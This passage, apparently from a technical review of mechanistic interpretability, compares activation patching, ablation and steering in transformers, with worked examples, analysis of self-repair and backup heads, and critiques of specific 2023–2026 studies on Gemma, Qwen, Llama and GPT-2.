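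Each component, or "carrier", writes a fixed direction into the residual stream. The coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly it does so on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is what one unit of that direction adds to the margin, and $c(x)$ covers everything else. Let D be the prompt that supplies the state and R the prompt that receives it. The two interventions then change the margin on R by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(D) - \alpha_i(R)] \qquad\quad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(R)$$

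The effect of patching a component depends on how its activation differs between the two prompts. Ablation depends only on the component's activation on the receiving prompt, so the size of one effect doesn't bound the size of the other.

Khemais constructs a case in which every patch changes the decision but no single ablation does. There are three components, each with a $\beta$ of 1 and an $\alpha$ of 1 on D and -0.5 on R, and $c$ is 0.5 on both. The margin is +3.5 on D and -1.0 on R.

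| Intervention on R | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | -1.0 |
| Patch any one component | +0.5 |
| Ablate any one component | -0.5 |
| Ablate all three | +0.5 |

A patch replaces -0.5 with +1, a change of 1.5, whereas an ablation only removes the -0.5. Someone who ran only the ablations might conclude that none of the components mattered, while someone who ran only the patches might conclude that each one controlled the decision.

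The patches have a less dramatic effect on the margin than on the decision, since each restores only a third of the gap (1.5 of 4.5). Copying a component's state from R into D lowers the margin by the same amount, from +3.5 to +2.0, but doesn't change the decision. Noising and denoising therefore change the margin by the same amount in this model, so the theorem concerns the difference between replacing a state and removing it. Khemais also links this kind of redundancy to restoration scores above 1, but the example doesn't support that. In an additive model, the scores of all the contributions sum to 1, so one can exceed 1 only if others are negative.

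The theorem is exact because it assumes that removing one component leaves all the others unchanged and that the margin is a linear function of the final state. In a real transformer, later layers recompute their outputs after an intervention, and normalisation makes the margin nonlinear. Khemais tested the theory on five small four-layer transformers with a vocabulary of ten tokens and no final normalisation. Across 39 ablations of one or more components, the additive model's predictions got worse as the measured interaction grew, with a rank correlation of -0.83. A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

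In another network of the same kind, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer on 85 per cent of prompt pairs. Ablating the weights behind that output still left 57 per cent of answers correct. These results fit the theorem but support it only weakly, because the patch replaced the MLP's whole output, while the ablations in the study removed at most eight directions from it.

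### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because later components compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They passed each layer's output through the unembedding to measure its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts and measured the total fall in the logit. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose information they might have used.

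In their examples, an attention layer soon after the ablated one increased its contribution, and some late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the study as finding that compensation makes up about 70 per cent of the loss, so the original component usually still has a measurable effect, though a much smaller one.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes self-repair as imperfect and noisy, and traces part of it to two mechanisms that don't involve a dedicated backup. One is normalisation. If removing a component shortens the final state vector, normalisation scales up what is left, including any remaining support for the answer. The other is "anti-erasure", in which neurons that usually subtract part of the answer subtract less when there is less of it.

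GPT-2 small has dedicated backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise protected the margin, they removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

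That last step distinguishes self-repair from ordinary redundancy. Two sites that always hold the same information can produce a noising score of zero without either reacting to the patch. With self-repair, the substitute's output changes after the intervention, so holding it at its original value reveals the damage that the change had offset.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each head, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. They rank heads by how much the effect increases. Their method scored 0.941, where 1 means that every known backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Holding the top eight heads in their ranking at their original outputs removed 0.90 of the margin, while doing the same to the eight known backups removed 0.57, so the known list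 probably leaves out some heads that take part in the repair.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to add heads to an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated text. The added heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but they did better than the next most active heads of the same type in only five.

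Some compensation may be part of a model's normal operation rather than a response to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary, unmodified runs, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and emerged during pretraining. In those five families, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about -0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and -1 means opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

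This affects how to read a patch to a single layer's output. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" and the next layer takes away 0.2 in response. Removing the first layer's output also removes the correction, so the measured drop in the margin is 0.8. These amounts are invented, since cosine similarity doesn't show how much of the correction affects any particular margin. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads found in GPT-2.

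### A null result and a misaligned hook

A grid can also have no high scores. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) took 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and added a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each. Marín then patched one layer at a time, copying the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, and scored each patch by how much it restored the correct answer's logit.

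In LLaMA-2 13B, the average score was about zero at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on questions that required specialist knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and no group of layers stood out. Marín concludes that no single layer accounts for either model's preference. The preference could come from many small contributions, or from one site that the patches missed.

StableLM-2 1.6B gave a very different result, scoring about 1.0 at every depth and averaging 1.38 on one type of question. Marín attributes this to a fault in the hook, the code that writes a saved state into the model. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other models, and the saved states no longer lined up with the layers that received them. According to this diagnosis, the hook inserted almost finished states throughout the network, so every layer appeared to hold the answer. Marín excluded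 the model and wrote a corrected hook, but had not rerun the experiment. Copying a run's saved states back into the same run would have exposed such a fault, because a misaligned copy changes the output.

A more basic problem also affects the null result. Marín describes the two runs as differing only in their final token, so by the rule for such pairs, a correct patch at that token must give a score of exactly 1 at every layer. The scores near zero in LLaMA-2 and Mistral therefore suggest that the patches did not work as intended, or that the prompts differed from the description. The paper's sample answers are whole sentences, and the rule would not apply to answers of that length. A score of 1 at StableLM-2's first layer is expected under the described design, but the average of 1.38 still points to an error.

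The choice of logit is also doubtful. At the position of an answer already in the prompt, the model predicts the next token. A high logit for the correct answer there means the model predicts a repeat of the answer, which is different from classifying it as correct. The null result is therefore weak evidence about where models process facts.

### Joint patches that separate the explanations

Marín is right that a sound null result would leave both explanations open. To get one, the prompts should differ before the answer position, for example in whether a client asking for investment advice is retired. Patching groups of sites in both directions would then distinguish four possibilities:

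| Explanation | Single patches | Joint patches |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent contributions | Small scores in both directions | Close to the sum of the single scores |
| Sites that the model needs together | Low when denoising, high when noising | High when denoising |
| Sites that can replace each other | High when denoising, low when noising | High when noising |
| A site outside the scan | Low in both directions | Low even with every scanned site patched |

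For example, if ten sites each restore 0.1 and together restore 1.0, the information is spread out and the contributions add up. If each restores only 0.02 but together they restore 1.0, the sites depend on one another. If patching all the scanned sites together gives a low score, that would be a reason to patch other positions before concluding anything about distributed processing.

Marín suggests patching several consecutive layers, but this adds little for the residual stream at one position. Patching several positions at one layer, or the attention and MLP outputs of several layers, would be more informative. With the residual stream, a researcher can start by patching every position at one layer, which must restore the full gap in a standard transformer, and then remove positions from the patch until the score falls. The last set of positions before the score falls is sufficient, though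 another set might be too.

Testing every combination is impractical, because a grid of 1,120 cells contains 626,640 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Gong and colleagues instead fix one known group and test every other component with and without it. On each prompt, this takes only two patched runs per candidate, plus two shared runs. However, the method needs a known group to start from, and patching one site at a time doesn't identify one if every patch scores near zero.

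Patching more sites together can also have a smaller effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin by 4.75 when they noised the 26 heads of the known name circuit, but by only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit pushed the output towards the right name while the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong one once the circuit was corrupted. Comparing only single heads with the whole set would have missed this reversal, so a joint test should include groups of intermediate size.

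## Steering and its relation to patching

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state instead of replacing the state. At a site with state $h$, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$, the strength, sets how far the state moves along it. A negative $\alpha$ moves the state the opposite way. As with a patch, the researcher measures the change in the decision margin. Some researchers rescale $v$ to length 1, so that $\alpha$ is a distance. Others keep its original length, so that $\alpha$ counts multiples of it. A strength of 10 can therefore mean very different things in two papers.

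### Constructing the vector

The most common steering vector is a difference of class means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some property and texts that don't, averages each group's states at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau used 500 generated texts per group in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). A single pair of prompts can be enough. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the state for "Hate" from the state for "Love" and added the result to GPT-2 XL, usually multiplied by a number between 3 and 15. Adding one prompt's state without subtracting the other's worked less well.

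If the two groups are matched pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the pairs' natural differences. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) paired "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with a neutral sentence about an email. To get the steering vector, Venkatesh subtracted the corrupted state from the clean state at the last token, averaged the differences over 50 such pairs, and rescaled the average to length 1.

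Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J prompts that demonstrate a task, such as a list of words with their opposites. To find the attention heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, patched in each head's average output from the correct prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten best heads on that task. Adding it at layer 9 raised accuracy on prompts with no demonstrations from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent over six tasks, while adding a whole layer's average state raised it to only 9.5 per cent. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same method with the top 2 per cent of heads. Because the method subtracts nothing, a function vector can also contain whatever those heads output on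 every task.

A researcher can also take $v$ from the model's weights, as the difference between the output vectors of two answer tokens, $u_A - u_B$. Adding this vector at the final state favours A over B by construction, so Bianco and Shiller used it to check their steering code. An optimiser can also search for a vector that changes the answer. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained vectors to favour the right answer at a strength of +1 and the wrong one at -1. The vectors pointed in different directions each time they repeated the training, so a vector that works isn't necessarily the only one.

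### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the margin against $\alpha$. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) fits a straight line to the average margin at seven strengths from -1.5 to 1.5 and calls its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure. A fitted slope is convenient, but it hides the shape of the curve, as the results for Gemma-2-9B-it show. Bianco and Shiller steered the last token at layer 15 with two vectors of length 1:

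| Steering vector | Change in margin at -200 | Slope near zero, per unit | Change in margin at +200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure mean minus pain mean | -1.563 | 0.000 | +0.938 |
| Output vector of "2" minus that of "3" | -59.188 | 0.413 | +49.813 |

They conclude that the pleasure vector has an effect mainly at large strengths. But a straight line that reaches +0.938 at a strength of 200 would rise by only 0.009 at a strength of 2, the largest they used to measure this slope. If the margins move in steps of 1/16, as they appear to, the measured slope would be zero whether the true curve was flat near zero or rose in a straight line. For layers 10 to 15, they report slopes of up to 0.006 near zero strength, but each is the change at +200 divided by 200, so these figures don't measure the effect at small strengths either.

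The curve for the output vectors saturates, meaning that further increases in strength have less and less effect. At 0.413 per unit, a strength of 200 would have raised the margin by 83, but it raised it by 50. Gemma 2 squashes every logit into the range from -30 to 30, so the margin can hardly go beyond 60 in either direction. Part of the saturation therefore comes from this squashing, which is the last step of the model.

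The effect of a steering vector can also reverse between adjacent layers. At layer 13, the pleasure vector lowered the margin by 0.688 at +200 and raised it by 0.563 at -200, the opposite of its effect at layers 12 and 14. This is not very surprising, because pain attached to "3" and pleasure attached to "2" are both reasons to choose "2", so it was unclear which way pleasure minus pain should move the margin.

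Other curves rise and then fall. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that one measure of steered behaviour in OLMo-2-7B rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, where the model's output had become incoherent. Pinto also compared steering in ordinary chat and in an agent that uses tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent was 0.067 times the effect in chat at one strength and 1.108 times at another. Testing only one strength could therefore suggest either that the agent setting weakens steering or that it strengthens it. Pinto recommends comparing the strengths at which the curves reach their midpoints, which were 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent.

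The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. In a simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the logits are a fixed matrix times $h + \alpha v$, so the margin between any two tokens changes linearly with $\alpha$. But the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, and the probabilities of most individual tokens rise and then fall. An S-shaped probability curve is therefore not evidence that anything inside the network has saturated.

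### The first-order link

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect as $g \cdot d$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin at the site and $d$ is the natural difference. The same approximation works for steering, which adds $\alpha v$ instead of $d$:

$$\Delta m_{\text{patch}} \approx g \cdot d \qquad\qquad \Delta m_{\text{steer}} \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

The slope of the dose-response curve at zero is therefore $g \cdot v$. If $v$ is the mean of $d$ over many pairs and $\alpha$ is 1, steering is an averaged patch. It has the same average effect as the individual patches if the gradient is the same on every prompt. Otherwise, the effects can differ. Suppose one prompt has $g = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, and another has $g = (-1, 0)$ and $d = (-1, 0)$. Each patch raises the margin by 1, but $v$ is zero, so steering has no effect.

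*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that it worked more reliably where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

The opposite case, a weak patch with a strong steering effect, can occur with only one prompt. Let $g = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0.2, 3.0)$. The two states differ by 0.2 in the direction that affects the margin and by 3.0 in a direction that does not.

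| Intervention | Change to the state | Length of the change | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | (0.2, 3.0) | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Steer 60 units along $d$ | (3.99, 59.87) | 60 | 3.99 |
| Steer 3 units along $g$ | (3.0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the gap between the clean and corrupted margins is 5.0, this cell has a restoration score of 0.04 and looks dark in the grid. Steering along the same difference, at about 20 times its length, moves the margin by 80 per cent of the gap. The results differ because patching applies the difference that the two prompts actually produce, while steering here magnifies it. Steering along $g$ can move the margin by 3.0 with a vector no longer than the patch's, but the two prompts hardly differ in that direction.

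### Where the linear account fails

The figure of 3.99 is calculated as if the gradient stayed the same over a distance of 60. The second-order error that Zhang and Wang describe grows with the square of the change, while the first-order term grows only in proportion to it. If the error is 5 per cent of the first-order term for a patch, the two are equal at 20 times the patch's length. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that even for real patches, gradient estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the effects and were about twice as large as the effects.

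Normalisation limits how far steering can push the margin. Suppose the model rescales its final state to length 10, and the margin is the rescaled state's component along one axis. Before steering, the state has length 10 and a margin of zero. Steering adds $\alpha$ times a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the state and has a component of 0.1 along the axis. The margin is then $\alpha / \sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}$. At a strength of $\alpha = 5$, the margin is 0.45, close to the gradient's linear estimate of 0.5. At $\alpha = 30$, it is 0.95, while the linear estimate is 3.0, and no strength can raise it above 1.0.

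Taimeskhanov and colleagues study transformers that normalise the state before each layer's attention and MLP and again before the unembedding. They prove that when a researcher adds a vector at every position and keeps increasing its strength, the logits approach those of the normalised vector alone, which do not depend on the prompt. Adding a vector for joy at a strength of 200 gave high probabilities to words such as "happiness" and "laughter".

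Gradient estimates of patching effects also have sources of error other than normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares versions of GPT-2 small with and without normalisation layers, and the estimates were no more accurate without the layers.

Attention can make strong steering more effective than the gradient predicts. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $w$ becomes large only when its score rises by about $\log(1/w)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. If a patch raises the score by 0.35, the weight increases from 0.001 to only 0.0014, and the patch has almost no effect. Steering 20 times as far raises the score by 7 and the weight to 0.52, so the site now attends mainly to a position that had almost no weight in either original run.

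The gradient $g$ can also differ from prompt to prompt. An antonym function vector has to favour "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". If $g$ were the same on both prompts, the vector would change the margin between "cold" and "small" by the same amount on each. Todd and colleagues found that the effects of function vectors fell sharply when the vectors were added in late layers, and they suggest that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the layers that follow. The fall shows that later layers have to process the vector, but they could in principle do so linearly. The antonym task is better evidence of nonlinearity, because one fixed vector produces different answers for different words.

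The margin may no longer be a good measure of a decision when steering pushes a model far from the states it normally produces. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes made punctuation the most probable next token. Pinto also steered with at least five random vectors of the same length as the real one to find where results stop being meaningful, and excluded a result if either midpoint lay beyond the strength at which the real vector's results no longer stood out from the random ones.

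### Differences in practice

A patch copies the whole state from one prompt, including details unrelated to the contrast under study. Averaging over many prompt pairs to make a steering vector removes much of that detail, along with any relevant information that differs from pair to pair. A patch also replaces the receiving state, whereas steering adds to it. Steering doesn't require a matched prompt, so a researcher can apply a vector computed from one set of prompts to any other text.

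Researchers choose the size of a steering vector, whereas the size of a patch is set by the difference $d$ between the two runs' activations. Steering and patching results are easier to compare if the steering strengths include $\alpha = 1$, which adds the unscaled mean difference, or if the researcher reports the length of $\alpha v$ as a multiple of the average length of $d$.

Steering also often changes several positions, while a grid cell patches only one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added their vector at every position in the prompt. When generating longer text, Todd and colleagues added theirs at the last token of the prompt and at each new token. To first order, the effect of steering 40 positions is the sum of the 40 individual effects, so the fair comparison is a joint patch of the same positions. Steering during generation also affects later tokens indirectly, because each new token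 becomes part of the context for the next. A margin measured at the first answer token doesn't include this effect.

### A calibrated margin for moral stance

Even a tiny vector will move the margin slightly, so a researcher needs a standard for what counts as an effect. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used neutral prompts to set that standard. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally", and measured the margin between permissive words such as "acceptable" and restrictive ones such as "wrong".

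The steering vector for each pair was the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token, rescaled to length 1 and added at ten layers at once. It therefore had the same direction as a patch but not the same size. At the highest strength used, 1.2, the added vector was at most 0.6 per cent as long as the MLP output at each layer.

Before the main test, they ran a sign probe, adding the vector at a strength of about 0.8 and reversing it if the margin moved the wrong way. They also steered neutral prompts, such as "The weather today is", at strengths up to 1.0. The margin changed by no more than 0.078 in 95 per cent of these neutral tests, so they counted steering as successful on a moral pair if it moved the margin by more than that in the expected direction.

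| Strength | -1.2 | -1.0 | -0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs above the threshold | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 20.1% |

The low rates at negative strengths are consistent with a reversible effect, because success requires a shift in the direction that positive steering aims for. The rates at 0.8 and 1.0 are more of a problem, because steering did no more to the moral prompts than to the neutral ones. By definition, about 5 per cent of the neutral measurements at these strengths also exceeded the threshold, counting both directions. Only the result at 1.2 stands out, but the threshold doesn't cover that strength. If the neutral effects grow in proportion to strength, the threshold there should be about 0.09.

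The jump from 3.5 to 20.1 per cent could occur even if the margin changed linearly with steering strength. For example, a pair whose margin moved by 0.070 at a strength of 1.0 would move by 0.084 at 1.2, crossing the threshold of 0.078. That threshold is small, since a change of that size moves an even choice only to about 52 against 48.

At a strength of 1.2, the margin moved towards the permissive words on 278 of the 284 pairs. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because Liga and Yu had already used the sign probe to choose each vector's direction by its effect on the same margin. They acknowledge that they chose the best strength on the same pairs they reported and have not yet tested random directions. The 284 pairs are also reworded versions of a smaller set of contrasts, so they amount to fewer than 284 independent tests.

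In a further check, steering changed none of 852 short continuations of neutral prompts. This is a weak test of side effects, because the model always chose its most probable token, and a small change in the logits rarely changes which token that is.

Liga and Yu then steered individual neurons in two late layers. They report that steering the five neurons that differed most between the prompts succeeded on every pair, and that changing the sign produced a reversal on every pair. They attribute the improvement over whole-layer steering to the effect being concentrated in a few neurons. The first-order formula suggests a simpler explanation, because the product $g \cdot v$ is a sum over neurons in which positive and negative terms partly cancel. Liga and Yu probed each neuron separately and chose the sign that raised the margin, which makes every term positive. They also halved the threshold,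 and the change to each neuron appears to have been about three times the length of the whole vector in the layer experiment. Randomly chosen neurons, with the same sign probes and strength, might have done nearly as well.

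## Studies that patched and steered the same model

In two studies from 2026, steering moved the margin at sites where patching had almost no effect. Both studies patched the last token of the prompt in the first half of the network, where that token may not yet have received the information that decides the answer. This accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement between the two methods.

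### Pain and pleasure in Gemma

Bianco and Shiller patched and steered the last token's state after layer 15 of Gemma-2-9B-it, in the task where the prompt attaches pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. Replacing the state with its average over either the pleasure prompts or the pain prompts left the margin of "2" over "3" at 1.25. Steering along the difference between these averages changed the margin by +0.94 at a strength of +200 and by -1.56 at -200.

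These results are compatible, because a patch makes a change of natural size and steering had no measurable effect at small sizes either. If the effect were linear up to +200, the two class averages would need to be about 13 units apart for a swap to raise the margin by 1/16, the step size in most of the reported margins. Bianco and Shiller don't report the distance between the averages, so a strength of 200 could be five or fifty times the natural difference.

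There may also have been no gap for the patch to restore. After several swaps of single attention heads that had no effect, the average margin was 1.25 on both the pleasure and the pain prompts, so the two groups probably started with equal margins. This is plausible because both kinds of prompt give the model a reason to choose "2". In a screening test, Gemma chose "2" in 494 of 498 valid replies when the prompt gave a numerical rating for pain, and in 486 of 497 when it gave one for pleasure. With neither pain nor pleasure in the prompt, it chose "3" all 50 times. Patching between that neutral prompt and a pain prompt would have been a much better test.

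The screening also raises doubt about the margin. With a margin of 1.25, a model that samples its answer should choose "3" rather than "2" about 22 per cent of the time, yet Gemma never chose "3" in its 498 replies to numerical pain prompts. The patching runs probably used different prompts or a different prompt format.

Another explanation is that the information reaches the last token in a later layer. Layer 15, which Bianco and Shiller describe as late, is the last of the 16 layers they studied, but Gemma has 26 more. Attention in those layers can still read the words about pain or pleasure from earlier tokens, regardless of what was patched in at the last token. In Rana's study of forbidden words, patches at the position that predicts the answer had almost no effect up to layer 17 of a 28-layer model. Layer 15 of 42 is proportionally even earlier, so a zero effect there may just be the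 usual result of patching the last token before the information arrives.

Bianco and Shiller attribute the null result to redundancy between components and to poorly matched source states. Both are possible, but the natural next step is to patch layers 16 to 41 before accepting either explanation. Their choice of token position is also open to question. Probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly at the last token from layer 0 onwards, but the states correlated most strongly with the digit logits one token earlier, at 0.985. They neither patched nor steered that earlier token.

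Removing the state's component along the pleasure-minus-pain direction lowered the margin by 0.125. Removal can have an effect even if a swap has none, because zero may be far from both class averages. Suppose the pain states average 30 along this direction and the pleasure states average 34. Swapping one average for the other changes the component by 4, while setting it to zero changes it by 30 or more.

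Steering the attention output of layer 14 had the strongest effects, +2.00 and -2.19. Bianco and Shiller conclude that late attention outputs are especially effective places to steer. But the model adds this output directly to the residual stream, so steering it amounts to steering the residual stream just before the layer's MLP. They computed a separate vector for this site, and that vector, rather than the site, may explain the larger effect.

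Swaps in layer 14 had small and inconsistent effects. Swapping the whole attention output separated the pleasure and pain prompts by 0.063, and swapping the outputs of all 16 heads separated them by 0.188. The two swaps should give nearly the same result, since the heads' outputs together determine the attention output. The 0.125 difference is as large as the ablation effect and larger than the effect of any single head, so the results for individual heads are weak evidence.

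Steering with the output vectors of "2" and "3" moved the margin by about +50 and -59, which shows that the steering code and readout worked. This check doesn't test the code for swapping states. It also doesn't show what an arbitrary vector of length 200 would do, which matters most at layer 13, where the pleasure direction had the opposite effect from its effect at neighbouring layers. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the relation between this direction and the decision changes with depth. It's also possible that any vector of that length moves the margin by about half a unit in either direction, and steering with random vectors would have tested this.

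### Function vectors in Qwen and Llama

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a function vector works by recreating the state the model reaches when it does the task unaided. They studied converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating from English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. The clean prompt contained ten correct demonstrations and a question. The corrupted prompt was the same except that the answers were shuffled among the demonstrations. The margin was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of another answer from the same task.

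The experiment used 64 new prompts per model and changed the last token's state after layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama. A reference patch put the clean state into the last token at that layer and every later one, which raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. Each score below is the average gain in margin divided by the average gain from the reference patch.

| Change to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
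|---|---|---|
| Clean state at one layer | 0.014 | -0.015 |
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's own natural difference, stretched | 0.612 | -0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, stretched | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | -0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | -0.316 |

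The last four rows are controls in which the added vector has the same length as the full function vector. That length was 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama. The median natural differences were 2.74 and 0.78, so the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long. The researchers had multiplied them by 15 and 10, which they chose because steering worked well at those strengths on separate prompts. If the reported lengths include these multipliers, as they appear to, the original vectors were about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural difference.

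Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural state at the layer where they add the vector. Their results support this, but don't show that the natural state is useless for the task, because it may become useful at a later layer.

The reference patch includes the last layer, so it must reproduce the clean run exactly for one-token answers. Longer answers can differ slightly because their later tokens still attend to the shuffled demonstrations. The scores are therefore close to ordinary restoration scores, and the 0.014 at layer 7 corresponds to a dark cell near the start of the last column of a patching grid.

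Such a cell should be dark, judging by where the function vectors come from. Shih and colleagues built Qwen's vector from heads in layers 16, 17 and 18, and Llama's from one head in layer 13. These heads have not yet run at layers 7 and 8, so the clean state at the last token probably contains little of the task information. The function vector supplies that information several layers before the heads would.

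A patch at the last token also leaves the shuffled demonstrations in place, so heads in later layers (13 to 18) still collect information about the wrong pairing of questions and answers. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state may be at another position, spread over several states or built later. Patching the last token at each layer in turn would help narrow down these possibilities. If restoration rose sharply around layers 16 to 18 in Qwen, the clean state would be sufficient there, and the conflict at layer 7 would arise mainly because the task state forms later.

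Vector length also explains part of the difference. In Qwen, the function vector scored 0.0073 at natural length. Multiplying that by 77 gives 0.56, close to the measured 0.544. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.43, about half of the measured 0.824. The confidence intervals for both natural-length scores include zero, so the effect could still be linear in vector length.

Another test is evidence against a linear effect. Shih and colleagues used the margin's gradient to remove the part of the function vector that affects the margin to first order. The rest worked about as well as the whole vector, with scores of 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama. They call the test inconclusive because bfloat16 rounding changed the vectors' lengths by about 0.01 per cent, ten times the tolerance they had set in advance. An error that small is unlikely to explain the result. The close match in Qwen may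 therefore be a coincidence, with most of the effect coming from nonlinear processing in later layers. When they added the vector only after the last layer, it had almost no effect.

They also tested how long the model depends on the added vector by adding it at the usual layer, letting some layers run, and then subtracting it. If those layers had converted the vector into a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, across two models and four tasks, subtraction removed the task-specific effect until late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama). The vector apparently stays in the residual stream, where later layers continue to use it. If its main effect comes from layers 13 and above, the natural difference at those layers would be a better standard for its length than the one at layer 7 or 8.

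The equal-length controls separate the effect of size from that of direction. In Qwen, adding a prompt's own natural difference at a strength of 1 turns the corrupted state into the clean one, so the patch and the stretched natural difference differ only in strength. The patch has almost no effect, scoring 0.014, but the same direction works well when stretched to about 77 times the length, where the score rises to 0.612.

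In Llama, magnifying the natural difference doesn't help, and only the function vector for the right task has a clear positive effect. That vector's direction must therefore contain something the natural difference at layer 8 lacks. Qwen is much less selective. The vector for another task did slightly better than the one for the past tense, and even a random direction gave about a third of its effect. A shift in Qwen's margin is therefore poor evidence that the vector supplied a rule for forming the past tense.

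Shih and colleagues last tested whether the vectors simply signal "choose the correct answer". They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then exchanged the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3 per cent of pairs and Llama on 70.3 per cent. The effect of steering didn't follow the exchange, which rules out a general signal for correctness.

### Studies where the methods agree

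*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is an early example of using patching to choose where to steer. Marks and Tegmark patched Llama 2 models to find the states that affected whether the models judged a statement to be true. They then steered those states along a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and could make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

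Venkatesh followed the same order with good and bad news in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The measure was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of words such as "noted" and "sorry". Over 100 prompt pairs, patches from good-news prompts into neutral ones had their largest effects at 53 to 66 per cent of the models' depth. Venkatesh then steered 50 unrelated neutral prompts at the median peak layer:

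| Model | Prompts moved towards positive words at +10 | Average change at +10 | Prompts moved towards negative words at -10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | +4.43 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | +3.07 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | +1.13 | 84% |

This result adds to the patching result because the prompts changed, and a sentence about borrowing a library book has little in common with one about a PhD offer. However, Venkatesh steered only at the peak layer, so the results don't show that it works better than other layers. Venkatesh also reports no comparison with random vectors.

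Patching and steering gave conflicting results for bad news. Patches from bad-news prompts had their largest effect at 14 to 27 per cent of the models' depth, so Venkatesh concludes that the models process bad news early. But steering with the bad-news direction at that depth had the opposite of its intended effect in Llama and only a weak effect in the Qwen models.

The disagreement may come from how Venkatesh chose the peak. The paper defines a patch's effect as the change in the score and the peak as the layer with the maximum effect. Patching in a bad-news state should lower the score, so this definition, taken literally, selects the layer where the patch lowers the score least or even raises it. That is likely to be an early layer where the patch does little. If Venkatesh instead ranked layers by the absolute size of the change, the disagreement needs another explanation.

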